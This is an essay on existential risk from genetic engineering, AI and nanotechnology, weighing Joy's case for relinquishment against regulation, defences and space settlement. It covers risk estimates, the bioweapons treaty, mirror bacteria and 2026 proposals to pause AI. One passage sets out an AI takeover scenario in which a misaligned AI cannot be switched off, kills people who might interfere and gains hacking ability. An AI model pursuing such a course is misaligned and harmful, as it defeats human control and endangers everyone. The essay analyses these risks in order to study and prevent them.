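# Genetic Engineering, AI and Nanotechnology: Preventing Catastrophe or Settling Other Worlds

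## The three technologies and how they could end humanity

Some scientists think that genetic engineering, artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology could one day cause human extinction. Genetic engineering alters the genetic material of living things. AI is the attempt to make machines do what otherwise takes human intelligence. Molecular nanotechnology, still largely a proposal, would use machines smaller than a cell to build objects atom by atom.

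Two statements from the turn of the century framed the debate over these technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy questioned whether humanity could survive them and argued that it should give up the most dangerous ones. The physicist Stephen Hawking proposed settling other worlds so that humanity could outlive a virus of its own making, as Roger Highfield reported in *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking* (2001).

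Joy's answer is a form of prevention, which means any measure that stops a catastrophe from starting, whether people forgo a technology or regulate it. Hawking's answer is settlement, which means communities living permanently off Earth, on the Moon, on Mars or in a built habitat. Prevention lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while settlement is meant to put some people out of its reach if one happens anyway.

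### Extinction and lesser disasters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term covers some futures in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove, but excludes nearly every disaster in recorded history. The philosopher Toby Ord surveyed existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that Covid was not an existential risk, although it may have killed more than 25 million people, about one in every 300 alive. He also said he knew of no scientifically established way in which an all-out nuclear war, fought with the arsenals of the time, would lead to extinction.

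Extinction is a demanding standard. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. It would still be existential if the survivors never rebuilt, but the claim that they wouldn't needs its own evidence. Forecasters often ask about smaller disasters, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity, and readers often mistake the answers for forecasts of extinction.

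### Why Joy put the three together

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had spent much of his career on computer networks, where a message that copies itself can get out of hand and, at worst, disable a machine or a network. He worried that the same thing would happen with physical objects. Self-replication, the ability of a cell, program or machine to copy itself, lets a small release grow, whereas a bomb, Joy wrote, "is blown up only once." He saw this ability in all three fields: in engineered organisms, in the tiny machines of nanotechnology, and in robots clever enough to build more robots.

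Joy also pointed out that building a nuclear weapon had taken scarce materials and closely guarded information, and that the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century were large undertakings too. He expected the new technologies to need no large facilities or rare materials, only knowledge, which is easy to copy. Companies seeking profit, rather than military laboratories, were doing most of the work, which made secrecy and control even harder. Hawking likewise said in his interview that nuclear weapons need large facilities, whereas a small laboratory can do genetic engineering, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (2001). The Register (2001) also quoted him as saying, "You can't regulate every lab in the world."

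Twenty-five years later, Joy's description fits genetic engineering well and AI rather badly. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies with enormous stocks of computer chips, and Ord observed in 2024 that nobody could run a leading AI laboratory as a charity or a side project any longer. But a finished AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, so Joy's point about knowledge applies again once somebody else has paid for the training.

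### The arithmetic of doubling

A population that doubles every T minutes grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t minutes. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), gives numbers for the most extreme case, a hypothetical machine that turns living matter into copies of itself. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) A minimal machine might contain 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. All the living things on Earth weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines.

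The final mass is about 7 × 10³², or 2¹⁰⁹, times the starting mass, so one machine needs 109 doublings to use up the biosphere. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per doubling, the machines would take 36 hours. Freitas thought 100 seconds was a reasonable copying time for a small machine, which would shorten this to about three hours.

After 55 doublings, halfway through, all the machines together weigh about 60 grams. Ten doublings before the end, they have used only a thousandth of the carbon they will eventually use, so anyone who waits for visible damage has very little time left.

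Bacteria have been able to double every 20 minutes for billions of years without overrunning the Earth, because they run out of food, the temperature is wrong, or something eats them. A doubling time measures how fast a population could grow without such limits, and the serious argument is over what the limits would be.

### A pathogen or an AI that left no survivors

A pathogen depends on its hosts to grow and spread. To end humanity, it would have to reach even people who meet almost nobody, and kill them along with everyone who was resistant or had gone into isolation on hearing the news. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that even the worst pandemic might miss remote islands and uncontacted Amazonian tribes. Joy particularly feared a disease like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which a bereaved molecular biologist makes for revenge. Such malice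 is plausible, but the story doesn't show that a disease would kill everyone, and no pandemic on record comes close.

An AI differs because it could hunt down survivors. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be why participants in a large forecasting tournament gave AI the highest chance of causing human extinction. The usual scenario begins with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. It becomes so capable that people cannot switch it off, then kills them, either because they might interfere or because it has other uses for the resources they live on. It would first need machines to do the work of the thousands of people who keep power stations and chip factories running, or it would soon stop working too.

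Joy's article describes two slower routes, neither of which requires machines to take anything by force. Joy found one in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He called Kaczynski's crimes criminally insane but felt obliged to answer his reasoning. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complicated that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the other route. Robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what humans can pay, and humans die out, much as most of South America's marsupials did after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Moravec conceded that governments could delay this for a long time by taxing the robots.

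In any of these cases, humanity could lose control without dying out. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the discussion under a *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026), guessed that if AI did take over, about half of the people then living would die as a result, and the chance of complete extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent. A permanent takeover could still be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, which is the main reason estimates of existential risk from AI are well above estimates of extinction risk.

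### Whether replicators could consume the biosphere

The warning about nanotechnology goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He proposed "assemblers", machines that would position individual molecules to build almost anything, including more assemblers. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to feed on anything could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", at least if nobody had prepared. This scenario became known as "grey goo". Joy quoted the warning at length and added that such a catastrophe might start with a simple laboratory accident.

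Freitas published his calculations in the same month as Joy's article, and they are still a good place to start. He disagreed about the risk of an accident. A machine that could digest every sort of living tissue, fuel itself and navigate outdoors would take long, deliberate design, so he thought it highly unlikely to appear by mistake. He then looked for physical limits on how fast such machines could spread if somebody built them.

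Some of the limits on replicators turned out to be weak. Replicators carried by the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe, but a release from a great many places would cut that to hours or less. Shortages of particular elements would also slow the copying. A shortage of sulphur would slow it most, by a factor of up to 41 for the designs proposed at the time, but a better design might need less sulphur.

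Heat sets a tighter limit. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as hard, carbon-rich machinery releases energy, and Freitas expected realistic designs to release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. At that rate, the last round of copying alone would release some 5 × 10²³ joules. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only when it is hotter. A rise of 4°C would let it radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts, so losing 5 × 10²³ joules would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and be easier to detect, and past a certain speed they would boil or burn the living matter they consume.

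So the three hours in the doubling example become many months. In another of Freitas's cases, where the average surface temperature rises to 27°C, heat begins to slow the machines when they amount to only 0.001 per cent of living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months, long enough that a watchful world would notice.

The conclusion depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that chemistry using a thousandth of that energy was possible in theory, which would let the last round of copying finish in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the environment. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. Even if people noticed the machines, they would still have to stop them. Freitas and Ralph Merkle judged in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.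 The most immediate danger on Freitas's list was a modest one, simple machines that ate a single uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar that binds asphalt.

In 2004 Drexler himself removed much of the reason to expect free-living replicators. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, mainly argues that molecular manufacturing does not need them at any stage. A workshop can make all the tools for a second workshop, so capacity can keep doubling, even though the tools cannot move around or draw fuel from their surroundings. Molecular factories could work in the same way, with their parts fixed in place and dependent on an outside supply of power, materials and instructions. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems that do not replicate themselves are also simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of runaway machines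 had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition.

Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needs to build a runaway replicator and that the tools of 2004 could not make one, though they did not claim it was impossible. Their argument answers most of Joy's fear of an accident. It does not address a person or state that wants such a weapon, so Joy's concern about deliberate use remains valid if the technology ever arrives.

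### Where the technologies stand in late 2026

In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. As of December 2026 no laboratory has reported a self-replicating assembler, or anything near one, and nobody yet knows how to make the machine in the grey goo scenario. Progress could speed up, because Drexler originally proposed designed proteins as a route to molecular machines, and protein design is advancing quickly.

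AI has moved much faster. The leading systems work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps, write and run programs, and continue for long stretches with little supervision. AI companies use them in their own research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can operate specialist scientific software directly, examine data and help researchers decide what to investigate next. The model also reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. It scored 100 per cent in a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for an earlier model. Breaking into computers is among the first things a misaligned system would need to do well, so this is a step towards the conditions for a takeover, though it is not evidence that the model wishes to misuse the skill.

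Joy guessed that robots of human intelligence might be possible by 2030. In the safety leaders' survey of February 2026, the median date for an even chance of AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence from a broader panel of AI experts. Part of the gap may be because people who expect such machines soon are more likely to go into AI safety.

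The new development in genetic engineering is help from AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. This work is obviously useful to medicine, and a protein that binds to a target is very far from an organism that spreads disease. The worry is that more people could gain the ability to cause a catastrophic pandemic. Ord argues that hardly anyone wants to, but that as the number of people who could grows, so does the chance that one of them would. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median biology and biosecurity expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and 1.5 per cent if language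 models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That fivefold rise deserves attention, though an epidemic of that size would still be tens of thousands of times smaller than extinction.

### Estimates of the risk

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives the best-known estimates. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, against about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. If these figures are roughly right, misaligned AI is about a thousand times more likely to cause such a catastrophe than all natural risks combined. Ord's table doesn't list nanotechnology separately. The figures are his own judgement as of 2020, and he warned that they were meant only "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby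 Ord's existential risk estimates*).

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in the series *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord gives too little support for his 1 in 30 estimate. Thorstad notes that other published estimates of biological risk are orders of magnitude lower, though he thinks they are scarcely better supported. His criticism has some force because it is hard for a disease to reach everyone, but weak support for a high estimate does not prove that a low one is correct.

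Ord reviewed his estimates in the 2024 talk and said that none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while pandemics and AI were "mixed". He found some hope in the fact that language models had absorbed a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. He also noted that they were not by nature agents, so the classic story of a machine single-mindedly pursuing its goal did not directly apply. But he expected people to make agents out of them, and people since have, so this second reason for hope is now much weaker than it was in 2024.

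Other forecasters have given both higher and lower figures. In 2022 a tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The results so far don't show which group to trust. The two did about equally well on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and success at forecasting three years ahead is weak evidence of accuracy about the year 2100.

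In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, which is well short of extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The median estimate for all causes was 15 per cent in the rapid case. The experts thought rapid progress was more dangerous mostly because it leaves society less time to adapt.

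The highest estimates come from people who work on the problem. The 59 respondents to the safety leaders' survey gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The organisers acknowledge that the sample leans towards people already convinced of the danger, and one critic in the discussion guessed that those invited represent perhaps 30 per cent of thinking in the field. Several respondents also wanted to separate extinction from disempowerment, which the question combined. One of them put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control, adding that such a future might not be bad.

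## The case for not building the most dangerous technologies

Bill Joy considered three ways for humanity to survive the new technologies and recommended the one that remained after he rejected the other two.

Joy rejected the idea of leaving Earth. He noted that some serious people already wanted to colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, which would travel from star to star and copy themselves as they went. If the boldest forecasts about robots were right, people might have to leave by the middle of this century. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, nearly all of humanity, and he suspected that the danger would follow those who left.

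Joy thought defensive technologies, which he called shields, would be either too slow or too dangerous. His example of a hopeless shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Drexler had proposed a shield against runaway replicators, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that immune systems sometimes attack the bodies they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking living things. He expected shields against robots and engineered organisms to be similarly dangerous, and doubted anyone could build them in time.

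That left relinquishment, Joy's word for choosing not to develop a technology, or not to seek certain knowledge, because it is too dangerous.

Joy's argument fails if his list of options is incomplete or if he is wrong to reject one of them, and both points can be disputed. His list omits ordinary regulation, such as licences and safety rules. His case against shields concerns missiles and nanomachines, and he extends it to biology in only a few lines. Yet vaccines have protected people for two centuries and are far less dangerous than smallpox. A colony might also be worth having alongside other measures, even if it saved only a few people.

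Joy's better argument is about timing, and it comes from the history of the atomic bomb. Many physicists at Los Alamos joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum, since the first test was almost ready. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that a race to develop the new technologies might be the greatest risk, because it would be so hard to stop once begun.

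### Verification, oaths and whistleblowers

Joy seems to have wanted to give up particular technologies rather than whole fields of research. He thought golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and he wrote about verifying that "certain" technologies had been relinquished. But he never listed them, so his article gives lawmakers little guidance on which technologies to prohibit.

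He said that for enforcement, governments would need a verification system like the one experts had been studying for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would have to look at computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal much more of their work, so the law would need new ways to protect their inventions. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like doctors' Hippocratic oath and report forbidden work, "even at high personal cost".

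Joy admitted that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons. Governments could separate most military nuclear work from civil work, and other countries can measure the radioactivity from a bomb test, but the new technologies do not divide into civil and military uses. Joy's rule was that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. By that rule, engineered pathogens are among the hardest cases, because vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same equipment and skills. AI is easier in one respect, at least for now, because a company would struggle to hide the data centre that trains a leading model.

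### The Biological Weapons Convention

Joy's main evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology was the United States' abandonment of biological weapons, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment". In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up the weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, and he asked for nothing in return. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined, and nearly all have.

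The American decision was partly self-interested. Joy explained that biological weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. A country that already had nuclear weapons was safer if nobody had biological ones. The same reasoning fits engineered pathogens today, but it fits AI poorly, because a government that gave up advanced AI would expect to lose wealth and military power to any rival that kept it.

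The Soviet Union also signed the convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention had no inspectors to contradict them, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

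Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme largely from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. So Joy was right that insiders may be the best check on a secret programme, though these scientists spoke up some 15 years late. One defector, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. The announcement was true, but without inspections the Americans had no good way to prove it.

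All of this was public knowledge when Joy wrote. Negotiators were then trying to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The record still gives some support to the case for giving up dangerous technologies. One of the two strongest military powers gave up a whole class of weapons and came to no evident harm, and today no government openly defends having them. But the record also shows that a ban without verification may not restrain a government determined to cheat, and if a pathogen could end humanity, a single violation might be enough to do so.

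### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have also stopped work voluntarily. In July 1974, American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it.

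In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait. One safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

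The moratorium lasted only about seven months and was meant to give people time to write safety rules, so it is a good precedent for a pause but not for permanent relinquishment. Conditions were also unusually favourable because the field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. Joy was writing about technologies that had already attracted large commercial investment.

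### Mirror-image bacteria

The closest thing to Joy's proposal in biology today is a call not to create mirror bacteria, which don't currently exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make such an organism, warned against making one in the journal *Science*. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community then took up the subject.

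They were worried because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. Because it might grow in soil and water, it wouldn't have to pass from person to person, so isolation would protect people less well than it does against ordinary diseases. Nobody knows how well such a cell would grow, but this is one of the few biological scenarios in which the isolation of remote communities would not clearly prevent human extinction.

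*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The synthetic biologist John Glass called creating it "a very, very bad idea" and said that nearly everyone agrees (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But Ireland reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, so the dispute is over which steps towards a living cell to forbid.

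In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for mirror-life research and other work it considers too dangerous, such as making pathogens more transmissible. No government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is wise at this stage. The American policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, and extending it to them would require an act of Congress.

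The same policy shows the harm that poorly drawn restrictions can do. The US government had already suspended 40 research projects in 2025, and they remain suspended. About half were connected with tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of dangerous pathogen research, as saying that the new rules could be too loose or too strict.

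Even so, mirror bacteria are about as good a case for relinquishment as anyone is likely to find. They are still years away, no business depends on them, and researchers can get most of the medical benefits from mirror molecules without making a living cell.

### Calls to stop or slow AI

AI has none of these advantages, yet far more people have joined the call to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement, as did tens of thousands of others.

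The statement's proposed ban does not cover existing AI or specialised systems for medicine or science, and it could eventually be lifted. But the statement does not explain how anyone would recognise dangerous work before seeing the result. Companies make AI systems more capable through a series of improvements, each useful, and no one knows which one would produce superintelligence.

People inside the AI companies have asked for something weaker. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the world to be able to slow down if it had to, which they said it could not yet do, but they did not ask for a pause. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stan (2026), in *1,134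 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the letter on 28 July, when it had slightly fewer names.

According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that more time would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These statements come from people who do the work, so they are good evidence that competition is a real obstacle. The explanation is also convenient for them, because it lets them carry on in the meantime.

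### Lost benefits and less careful builders

Within weeks of Joy's article, the philosopher Max More set out both of the standard objections to relinquishment in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). First, he called the policy unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so they had little hope of stopping every company and hidden group from pursuing technologies that also cure diseases. Second, he argued that if only the responsible gave up the work, they would disarm themselves and leave the power to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

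More also called relinquishment unethical because billions of people suffer from illnesses that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Relinquishment would be the right choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and required giving up little, but More denied that it would meet either condition. He was willing to give up particular dangerous designs where safer ones would do, an idea he took from the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

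Delaying a technology may cause deaths it would have prevented, but their number has a rough upper limit. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a new technology would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the people now alive, whereas extinction would kill everyone. So even if future generations count for nothing, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. More could reply that no delay would lower it that much. He also said that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it did improve the odds, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. People who would die in pursuit of that progress might reasonably object to his making that choice for them.

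More's warning about disarming the responsible has become the usual argument against pausing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he also calls building too fast reckless, and in September he endorsed slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

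Supporters of a pause can reply that winning a race does little good if the winner cannot control what it has built. A misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous to Americans if an American company built it. This reply is strong if careful developers are about as likely to fail as careless ones. It is weaker if, as Amodei believes, the right choices can make the risk very small, because then it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first. Much of the disagreement over competition therefore depends on how hard it is to control such a system.

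Both sides can find support in the history of biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union did not, as More would have predicted, but the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that fell behind in AI might have no comparable deterrent.

### Whether delaying AI would lower the total risk

Another objection is that a world waiting for advanced AI would still face every other danger, without AI's help. McAleese (2022) tried to quantify this in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, while a step risk comes all at once, when somebody introduces a new technology. Superintelligence is a step risk, and if its introduction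 went well, the AI might be able to remove the other dangers.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. Each year of delay would then lower the risk by about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's figures, he estimated that each year of waiting would add about 0.003 percentage points of risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, some 300 times less than the delay would remove.

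The step risks from other technologies are much larger. McAleese combined Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics with 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Treating all three as independent, he arrived at about 8 per cent this century, close to Ord's figure for AI. Some people conclude that AI should come first, so that a superintelligence could help humanity face the other technologies. McAleese was wary of this plan because hurrying would leave less time to make the AI safe.

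Delaying superintelligence by a year makes catastrophe less likely if the safety research done in that year reduces the risk by more than the delay adds. Let A be the chance that a superintelligence built now would cause a catastrophe, d the amount by which another year of safety research would reduce that chance, and h the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything else. Assume that a safe superintelligence would end all the other risks. If people build it now, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − A. If they wait a year, the chance is (1 − h)(1 − A + d). For small values of h, waiting is better when d is greater than about h(1 − A).

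If McAleese's 8 per cent is spread evenly over a century, h is about 0.09 per cent a year, including the state risks. With A at 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile if a year of research lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.045 percentage points. McAleese's guess is one point, more than 20 times that threshold, so delay would be worthwhile even if his guess were much too high. The advantage would shrink as the easier problems were solved. If research removed 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, delay would remain worthwhile for roughly 120 years, until the AI risk had fallen to about 4 per cent.

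The 120-year figure is not a reliable estimate of how long a pause should last, because the rate of progress in safety research is a guess and the risk from engineered pandemics may rise steeply as the technology spreads. McAleese also pointed out that computer chips would keep getting cheaper during a delay, until many small groups could afford to build a superintelligence, perhaps with no safety staff. A long pause would therefore have to restrict hardware too.

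AI is likely to make engineered pandemics easier to create, so slowing it would reduce part of the risk that McAleese counted against delay. He also expected safety research to become more useful as superintelligence came closer, because researchers could study systems more like the final one, so a year's delay shortly before superintelligence would be more valuable than a year's delay long before it. On the available estimates, exposure to other dangers is a good reason to avoid a delay of centuries but not a delay of a few years.

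### What one company can achieve alone

The calculation assumes that a delay slows everyone. Late in 2026 Anthropic tried a short delay on its own, postponing the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

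The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. The six weeks might still be useful for Amodei's stated aim of improving the security and alignment of the next model.

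Lifland expects more from rules that apply at every step. If companies had to wait 14 days before using each new model to help develop the next, and kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. These medians come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but it makes sense that repeated waits add up, while delaying a single training run has little lasting effect.

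Rivals would also use the time to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best public models with the best "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so both estimates could understate the real lead.

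If one leading company stopped today, anybody might be able to download a model as good as its current public one by the spring. Anthropic has made much the same argument. In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), it said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing. But the lag measures how quickly followers reach a level that somebody else has already passed. If all the leaders stopped, the followers would have nobody to imitate and might take much longer to go further.

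For this reason, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would mainly buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Nixon's renunciation is an encouraging precedent for pausing first, since a treaty followed in less than three years. But Soviet officials did not believe him, so China would need to be able to check an American pause on AI.

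## The case for regulating development and building defences

Many people who take these dangers seriously want to keep the technologies' benefits, forbid or license the worst uses, and have defences ready before the dangers arrive. They ask people to give up less than Joy did, so more might agree. But their approach depends on rules that dangerous people cannot easily avoid and on defences that arrive in time.

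### Forbidding dangerous designs

Kurzweil called his version "fine-grained relinquishment". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he shared Max More's objections to giving up whole fields and warned that a ban would drive the work underground. He would forbid particular designs, especially machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Joy's position was closer to Kurzweil's than their dispute suggests.

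In his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, More mentioned two proposals for making replicators safe by design. Drexler recommended machines that soon stop working unless people supply them with an essential ingredient that is rare in nature. Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine receives its instructions from a central transmitter instead of carrying its own plans, so it stops copying itself if the transmissions stop.

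The Foresight Institute, which Drexler started in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, turned such ideas into voluntary guidelines after a workshop in 1999. Under the guidelines, a machine must be unable to replicate in an uncontrolled environment and should depend on a fuel or ingredient not found in nature. Its instructions should be free of copying errors, so that it cannot evolve, and other people should be able to trace its origin. Nobody inspects the work, and a developer who ignores the guidelines faces no penalty.

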